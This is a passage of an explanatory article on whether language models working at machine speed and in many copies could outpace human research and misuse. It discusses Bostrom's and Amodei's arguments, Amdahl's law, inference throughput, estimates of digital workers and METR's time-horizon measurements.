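# Could language models working at machine speed outpace human researchers, in discovery and in misuse?

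## What is the throughput argument?

The throughput argument is that language models could finish a piece of research, or an attack, well before people could, because they write faster than people do and whoever has one copy can run many. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, including computer code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out most of the ideas behind the argument in 2014. Ten years later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it its best-known slogan, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

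A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. For example, it may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

Speed can also mean two things that are easy to confuse. Serial speed is how fast one running copy of a model gets through a single chain of work. Throughput is the total work that all the copies complete per unit of time. If a hundred copies each spend an hour trying to prove the same theorem, throughput is a hundred attempts an hour, but each attempt still takes an hour.

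### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Models can do a certain class of tasks about as well as a skilled person.
2. On those tasks, each copy works faster than a person.
3. Many copies can run at once.
4. The outputs add up, so that a thousand copies get through something like a thousand times the work of one.
5. Therefore work of this kind that takes people years could take models far less time.

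Premise 3 follows from how computers work. Unlike an experienced chemist, a trained model can be copied, because it is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough chips can start another copy, which begins with everything the first one had learned.

Premise 2 depends on the task as well as the computer. In a footnote to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei estimated that the models of the day took a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 seconds to write one, which he reckoned was 10 to 100 times human speed. That seems fair for reading and writing pages. If a page has 500 words, the model writes about 25 words, or 33 tokens, a second. A person who reads the page in two minutes and types one in twelve is about 60 times slower at reading and 36 times slower at writing. But the premise is about how fast models finish tasks. An agent may produce thousands of tokens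 of trial and error for every line it keeps, and it has to wait while a program compiles or a simulation runs. Measuring how much of the advantage remains requires timing whole tasks.

Premises 1 and 4 are claims about research, so chip specifications can't settle them. Whether premise 1 holds varies by task and changes with each new model. Premise 4 is about how pieces of intellectual work combine, which people were debating long before language models could do such work.

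### From Bostrom to the country of geniuses

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly outperform human minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and can be improved by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it isn't necessarily faster at the tasks humans can do.

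The throughput argument relies on speed (premise 2) and on the collective form (premises 3 and 4), but not on quality. If it works, it works even for models no cleverer than a competent researcher, which is a large part of its appeal.

Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is roughly 900 years). Bostrom adds that a dropped teacup would seem to such a mind to take several hours to fall. He means this to convey the mind's speed, but it also illustrates the main difficulty, which is that thinking faster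 doesn't speed up physical processes. A thesis that depends on growing a cell culture for three weeks can't be written in an afternoon, however fast its author thinks.

Language models are much more like a crowd of moderately fast minds than one mind at 10,000 times speed, and a crowd has drawbacks that a fast individual lacks. *Superintelligence 5* lists them: someone has to break the task into parts that can run in parallel, the parts have to communicate, and no single part finishes sooner. Its example is looking up a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little faster than one. Human groups partly make up for these drawbacks because their members have different knowledge and approaches. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they probably benefit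 less in this way, although instructions and further training can make copies differ.

In the discussion below the guide, a commenter took the point much further. Using four lists of significant advances in science and technology, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output stayed flat. The commenter's explanation was that the scientific community is organised in a way that leaves it unable to absorb, or even notice, most of what its members produce. If so, premise 4 fails, because the work of a million more researchers would mostly go unread. The evidence is thin, since the count was unpublished and the growth in scientists was a guess from the growth in journals. Others in the thread thought it more likely that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries.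 One who worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, said each publishable experiment had been far harder than the one before. On this second explanation, extra researchers still help, but with diminishing returns. Another objection in the thread also seems right. If the number of scientists made no difference, the world could shrink its scientific establishment to its size in the 1700s and lose nothing.

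Amodei's definition of what he calls "powerful AI" combines all three of Bostrom's forms. He gave it in 2024 and repeated it word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including internet access. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit this speed, a condition the slogan leaves out.

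The numbers are imprecise. Later in the 2026 essay, Amodei imagines the country as 50 million people and says that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than humans, but in the same sentence he gives the country ten cognitive actions for each human one. This difference of more than tenfold matters little for an essay on national security, but it matters a lot for estimating whether a ten-year research programme would take one year or one month.

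### One set of premises, a hope and a fear

The premises don't depend on the purpose of the work, so their implications for medicine extend to anything else that consists of the same kinds of task. Amodei has applied the argument to both discovery and misuse. In his hopeful 2024 essay, he predicts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

To support this, he estimates that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make them. He argues that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. If the delay was due to the lack of an idea, more minds looking for ideas would have helped.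 CRISPR is a good example, but it was chosen in hindsight, and it is little help in estimating how many other discoveries had to wait for an instrument or a measurement.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear from the same country of geniuses. One of his five worries is that people who are already malicious could use the geniuses. He argues that mass destruction has so far required both motive and ability, which rarely occur together because people with the skill to cause a catastrophe tend to have careers, discipline and a lot to lose. A model that lends expert skill to anyone would give that ability to people who have the motive.

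This fear hardly depends on throughput, since a single patient copy working at human speed would be enough. Volume and speed bear more directly on misuse that gains from many attempts or targets, such as fraud, or that is a race against defenders, such as exploiting a software flaw before its owner repairs it. People who cite the "country of geniuses" as a danger often treat these two worries as one, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. By November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the hope and the fear had become a single idea, that AI captures the power of cognition and so can bring "great good *and* great ill".

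### Amdahl's law

The standard objection to the throughput argument comes from computer design. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl argued against the trend of building computers from many processors working in parallel. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the last. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but would hardly cut it by two-thirds. Between a fifth and a seventh of the work would therefore remain sequential, so no number of extra processors could raise throughput more than five to seven times.

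Later writers turned the argument into a formula. Let a project take one unit of time. Someone speeds up a share f of it by a factor s, so that this share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speed-up of the whole project, S, is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If reading, analysis, coding and writing take up 80% of a five-year project, and models do all of that 100 times faster, four years of work shrink to about two weeks. The rest of the project still takes a year. The overall speedup is therefore 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, and even infinitely fast models could not raise it above 5.

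| Share of the work sped up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 80% row, increasing the models' speed from 10-fold to 100-fold adds only a third to the overall speed. At 100-fold speed, raising the share from 80% to 95% more than triples the overall speed. So past a certain point, the share of the project a model can take over matters much more than how fast it writes.

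The five steps also depend on an unstated premise, which the formula makes explicit, that the tasks models can do take up nearly all of a project's time. Bostrom (2009) came close to asserting this in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question, written years before his book. He wrote that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Amodei's forecast for biology is more cautious. If a field advances ten times faster while its sped-up part runs 100 times faster, then by the formula the untouched part is about 9% of the original work. He attributes the gap between his premises and his forecast to limits other than intelligence, such as the time experiments take. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, which would raise f over the years.

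Computer designers found a different reply to Amdahl, and it partly applies to research. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The team at Sandia National Laboratories got speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021 by making the problems bigger. Gustafson pointed out that people with a larger machine usually run a finer-grained problem in the same time, rather than the old problem in less time, while the serial part takes about as long as before. If a fifth of the running time is serial and the other four fifths use 100 processors, the machine does about 80 times as much work as a single processor would in the same time (0.2 + 0.8 × 100).

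The same 80/20 split therefore gives a speedup of 4.8 times for how soon one particular result arrives, but 80 times for how much work gets done in a year. A similar distinction seems to lie behind two judgements in Amodei's 2024 essay. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the rates are similar. He thinks experiments impose a fixed delay that a single year leaves little room for, but that a great deal of work can go on in parallel. Gustafson's argument holds only if the slow part does not grow with the volume of work. If every new drug candidate needs its own trial, and hospitals can run only so many trials, trial capacity limits the gain in output.

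*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both formulas to AI agents. Agents correspond to processors, routine subtasks to parallel work, and anything new enough to need human thought to the serial share. In this model, adding agents lets people finish more routine problems in the same time, but does not help them finish a novel one any faster. The paper's simulations are built on the model's own assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that they do not prove the model. How large the novel share is in a real project, and whether it must stay with humans, are empirical questions.

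The same dispute has arisen over AI research itself. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has AI speeding up AI development by very large factors. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputed this. In an exchange that followed, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a defender of the objection imagined AI as vastly superhuman at 150 of the activities involved in AI research, moderately superhuman at 40 more and of little help with the last 10. If those 10 make up even 1% of the workload, progress can speed up at most 100 times. The defender granted that this is too simple, because a researcher who chooses experiments superbly needs fewer of them, which reduces even the work that nobody can speed up. A follow-up post, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, conceded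 some misreadings of the scenario. Its author still found the highest factors hard to accept, but allowed that this might be a failure of intuition.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts plausible upper bounds on the speedup at about 100-fold for cognitive tasks and 25-fold for physically running experiments. These bounds are generous, because both come from the best documented cases, often under conditions that favoured the machines. At those rates, a project split evenly between the two kinds of task would run 40 times faster. If 5% of the original time were spent waiting for an ethics board or for patients to enrol, and that wait were not shortened, the project would run about 14 times faster.

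## How much human work can a data centre of models do?

Anyone who knows what chips a data centre holds can estimate how many tokens it produces per second. Converting tokens into human work takes two more numbers: how many tokens a model uses on one attempt at a task, and how often an attempt succeeds. Then

tasks completed per second = (tokens per second ÷ tokens per attempt) × success rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task takes a skilled person 8 hours. A model uses 2 million tokens per attempt, works at 100 tokens per second and succeeds half the time. One attempt takes 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours, so a single copy is hardly faster than the person. But a cluster of chips that produces 10 million tokens per second could run 100,000 copies at once. Together they would finish five attempts per second, or 432,000 a day. If someone can tell which attempts succeeded, the cluster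 completes about 216,000 tasks a day, as many as 216,000 people would in a working day.

A customer waiting for one particular result gains much less. Ten copies that start together on the same task have a 99.9% chance of at least one success, provided their failures are unrelated, but the answer still takes 5.6 hours. A person working a five-day week needs four weeks to complete twenty such tasks in sequence. Models running ten copies on each task in turn would need 111 hours, or less than five days, if checking were instant. That is about six times faster, mostly because the models work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which accounts for a factor of 4.2.

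The number of tokens per attempt is the least certain figure. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, according to the research group Epoch AI. Eight hours of work would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 2 million is a reasonable guess. However, the assumed speed is generous. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives speeds of roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second for leading models in May 2026. At those speeds, one attempt at the illustrative task would take 9 to 19 hours, longer than the eight hours a person needs.

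At 45 tokens per second, a copy produces 162,000 tokens an hour. By this arithmetic, it is faster than a person only on tasks that need fewer than 162,000 tokens per hour of human work. The implied speed is far below the 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. The estimate may somewhat understate what agents can do, because real coding sessions include bursts of sub-agents that divide up a job, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware.

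Token counts can also mislead because models read most of those tokens rather than write them. An agent usually rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts. A typical coding request has about 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. Converting all those tokens into hours of human thought would count the same text many times.

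### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or a few copies fast. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. This takes about as long for one user as for a hundred, so operators group users into batches. One pass through the weights then produces a token for every user in the batch.

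Each user also adds work, because the chip stores data on every conversation, known as the KV cache, and has to read that at each step too. An extra user therefore makes each step a little longer but adds one token to its output. Eventually the chip reaches the limit of how fast it can do arithmetic. Beyond that point, adding users slows everyone down and total output stays flat.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With B users, one round takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds up to about 870 users, and 1.5B milliseconds after that. These formulas give the following speeds:

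| Users at once | Time per round | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 670,000 |
| 3,480 | 5.2 s | 190 | 670,000 |

When a rack serves 870 users instead of one, each user's speed falls by a third, but the rack's total output rises nearly 600-fold. Increasing the number of users further, to 3,480, doesn't raise total output.

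Real racks are slower. After comparing its formulas with 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the rack would realistically produce about 400,000 tokens per second. That figure already includes the gain from a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead. Epoch AI also estimated a delay of about 5 milliseconds at every step, which limits a user to 200 steps per second even on an otherwise empty rack. Long conversations slow the rack further because the notes the model keeps on them grow. When each user sends 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its maximum output at about 130 users.

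Price follows the same pattern, since users in a batch share the cost of the chips. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which serving 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut costs by a factor of 2.6. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculated the highest serial speed an operator can offer at each price per token. His calculation includes the time chips spend passing data to each other, which limits how much speed an operator can gain by spreading a model over more chips.

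In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) imagines 1,000 specialised chips of the year 2027 running a model with 10 trillion weights. If every chip holds its own instance and serves 440 conversations, there are 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. If ten chips share each instance and serve only ten conversations, there are 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy in the second arrangement runs 30 times faster, but total output falls by 93%, from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. So fulfilling a forecast of "millions of copies at 100 times human speed" would take many more chips than reaching either that number of copies or that speed alone.

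Models can run faster on better hardware. Dean lists an existing Cerebras chip, the size of a whole silicon wafer, that reads its memory almost 6,000 times faster than the H100, a standard NVIDIA chip. But it has only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as the H100, so a large model has to be spread across many of these very expensive chips.

### How many workers is that?

*Counting AGIs* quotes an early estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of its GPT-4 model in parallel, each producing 10 words per second. Later estimates define more explicitly what counts as a worker, and the answer depends more on that definition than on the number of chips.

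Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimated the number at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. OpenAI's chips for running models, equal to about 480,000 H100s, could have produced 10 to 100 trillion. A separate calculation from usage gave 20 trillion, assuming 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens again for other companies' software. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

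Epoch AI then converted tokens into human workdays in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, which makes an eight-hour day 240,000 tokens and gives OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. The second counts the tokens GPT-5 needs to do eight hours' worth of METR's tasks, which is 0.8 to 8 million and gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two methods. Others have instead divided a company's computing power by a guess at that of a human brain, which would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers.

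The exchange rate from METR's tasks seems better, because it at least compares finished work. But it applies only to tasks the model can do, which is a serious limitation. Epoch AI itself warns that 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees.

Company figures also support the lower, task-based rate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. That equals four extra workers per employee at the thinking-speed rate, but only between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter at the task-based rate. The higher estimate is implausible because Meta would surely have noticed a fivefold increase in its workforce. Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher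 ran grew only 1.6-fold. Experiments need computing power of their own, so this comparison understates how much the extra tokens contributed to other kinds of work.

More recent data on chips and prices change the 2025 estimate only modestly. The estimate assumed that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the total at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million, which would raise the hardware side of the calculation by about half. The estimate also priced an hour of human work at $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens, compared with the $50 to $100 a software engineer earns. By May 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens, three times as much as GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6 cost $4. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the hour would cost $3 to $30 with GPT-5.5 and $0.40 to $4 with Kimi. The best models have become more expensive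 per token, but Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of any fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Dean's forecast goes much further. By the end of 2027, he expects the leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using just 6% of its computing power. He keeps the share low because running more copies as AI researchers would leave them short of computing power for experiments. He takes human thinking speed to be 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second, which is faster than Epoch AI's 380 words per minute. The forecast's detailed figures for the last quarter of 2027 are lower, at 600,000 copies and 430 tokens per second, or about 33 times human speed. These copies would produce less than 40% of the tokens implied by the headline figures, perhaps because the detailed figures are averages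 over a quarter of rapid improvement.

So far, Dean's forecast has been more accurate on chips than on speed. He expected the leading company to have an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025. OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.7 million over that year, which fits. For the first quarter of 2027, he expected 230 tokens per second, about 18 times human thinking speed. Public models in May 2026 ran at two to five times human thinking speed. Companies choose public speeds partly to keep prices down, and they could run a model faster for their own researchers. But the forecast also relies on a chip with 200 times the H100's memory speed, and on a model that shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable.

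The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* tests the forecast's exchange rate on an Anthropic experiment with automated researchers, which cost about $22 per researcher-hour. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, that buys at most about a million tokens. A person thinking at 13 tokens per second would need 2.67 working days to produce that many. But a single copy writing 45 tokens per second could produce only about $4 worth in an hour, equal to about three and a half hours of human thought. The rest of the money presumably went on reading, or on several copies working at once.

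*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the world could run, based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the equivalent is 8 billion employees. These figures count only hours, leaving out how fast the agents work, how often they succeed and whether anyone has enough work for them. Li and Bye also note that delays in building data centres could hold back the hardware.

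The capacity to run agents has been growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures this capacity directly by replaying recorded coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can serve per megawatt without falling below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200, but this is its best result, on one model at one speed target.

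### Do a thousand copies do a thousand times the work?

In the illustration, the 216,000 tasks are separate, so their results add up. It is harder to say what 100,000 copies achieve when they all work on the same problem.

The simplest method is for every copy to try independently. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

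1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task on only 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Choosing one of the hundred answers at random would still give only a 2% chance of success, so a person or a program has to find the one or two good ones, which may cost more than producing all hundred.

The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated. Suppose 2% is the average success rate over a large set of problems, but the model solves half of them 4% of the time and can't solve the rest. A hundred attempts then solve 98% of the solvable half, or 49% of the whole set. In the extreme case, the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others, so a hundred attempts solve no more problems than one attempt does.

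Copies of one model share blind spots, so they probably fail in many of the same ways. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make copies more diverse than a human team, but says today's copies are much less diverse.

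Most research takes more than repeating one attempt, so copies of a model have to divide up the work. A researcher working ten times faster than normal can do the work of ten ordinary researchers in the same time, by doing the parts one after another. Ten ordinary researchers can't always match the fast one, because some steps need the result of the step before. *Superintelligence 5* adds that one fast mind can try different approaches at different times, which removes part of the advantage that groups get from diversity.

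Researchers working in parallel may also duplicate each other's work. Trammell contrasts research with manufacturing, where a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If two research teams produce the same blueprint, the second copy is almost worthless. One fast researcher remembers what they tried yesterday, but ten researchers have to keep telling each other, and there are 45 pairs among them.

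To illustrate steps that must come in order, he uses the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. No number of extra engineers with today's tools could finish this in ten minutes. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, applies the same idea to research funding. Money speeds up a project when researchers can explore several promising routes at once and get test results quickly, but it helps much less when each sub-problem depends on the solution to the last.

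Economists usually summarise these losses with one exponent. In their models of growth, N researchers make progress at a rate proportional to N^λ, where λ (lambda) is typically between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, ten researchers are ten times as productive as one. At λ = 0.75 they are 5.6 times as productive, and at λ = 0.5, 3.2 times. The losses grow with the number of researchers. At λ = 0.5, a million researchers do the work of a thousand perfectly coordinated ones.

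If all the researchers also work s times faster, and don't have to wait for anything outside the computer, progress is proportional to s × N^λ. Of Dean's two arrangements of the same chips, the fast one has 30 times the speed and the slow one has 440 times the copies, so they make equal progress when 440^λ = 30, which means λ = 0.56. The 440,000 slow copies make more progress if λ is higher, and the 1,000 fast ones do if it is lower. Dean expects companies to shift somewhat towards speed in 2028, as extra copies become less useful.

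λ is hard to measure because when a field adds researchers and each produces less, they may be getting in each other's way, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Trammell also argues that a constant exponent is too optimistic when N is very large, because N^λ grows without limit and the robot factory example shows that progress can't. He proposes a ceiling that depends on "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Copies of a model may start with a higher ceiling than people because they can begin with identical knowledge of a project and share code and experiment records without years of training, but raising the ceiling further is itself a research problem.

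Naam thinks the evidence already points to steep diminishing returns. He says extra agents help solve many problems sooner, but gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In his comparison, the measured gains are far below those assumed in forecasts of runaway AI progress. He grants that there is less experimental data than he would like, and his curves for a billion agents are extrapolations. Trammell suggests testing this more directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point, the results would separate the losses from crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

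## How quickly do models finish tasks that take people hours or days?

To learn whether a model can finish a day's work, and how long it would take, someone has to give the same tasks to models and to people, because token counts can't show either. The best-known results of such comparisons are METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, but it may finish them in much less time.

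### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. A program scores every result. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours.

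The team then timed professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated their lengths themselves. Each model tried each task about eight times.

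The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is p, and the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 88% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

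Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about three minutes, but the data can't support that figure. Nine months after the paper, METR published a list of the metric's limits in which one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be broken or wrongly scored, or even a perfect model would seem to fall short of 99%.

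### The latest horizons

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week |

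METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The last row comes from its November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The growth has sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent rate at about four months, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for the November update. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months. Even people close to the measurements have underestimated the growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the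 end of the year and thought it 80% likely to stay below about 40 hours, roughly a working week. By March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Estimates for individual models are imprecise, though. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to use in fitting the curve, and the longest tasks also have the poorest human data. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Faisal notes that most of the human times behind the November update are also estimates.

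The trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon, because most errors move all the models up or down together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

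Each doubling of the time a task takes people may also not make it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The best models went from 3 to 30 minutes between March 2024 and early 2025, so the choice of scale may explain part of the apparent acceleration in that period. It can't explain the growth since then, which has all been on longer tasks.

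### What a horizon leaves out

These figures don't measure speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only a rough estimate of it, that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. The agents take fewer steps, often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR gives no exact times because these depend on who runs the model and how.

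That is quicker than you would expect from the token counts, because an agent reads most of its tokens, which takes far less time than writing them. GPT-5 might use 300,000 tokens on an hour-long task, and writing them all at 45 tokens a second would take almost two hours. The comparison also leaves out every task the agent fails, and a person waiting for a result has to count those.

Rerunning the agent helps only partly. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So even unlimited attempts, with a perfect way to identify the successful ones, would probably raise its success rate only from about half to about two-thirds.

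METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who knows the earlier steps can understand. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could split them up. The horizon therefore measures performance on work that extra copies do little to shorten, which makes it a useful complement to counts of how many copies a data centre can run.

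METR's list of limits contains several that bear on how far the results carry over to other work:

- Horizons differ enormously between fields. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.
- The tasks are self-contained and well-defined. Most projects that take people months involve other people, and METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the model and a human.
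- Some work is worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely delegate ten hours of work.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over. A better model needs help less often, but each failure may take longer to sort out.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR timed at eight hours could take someone who knows the code 30 to 90 minutes.

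### Tests that set models against people

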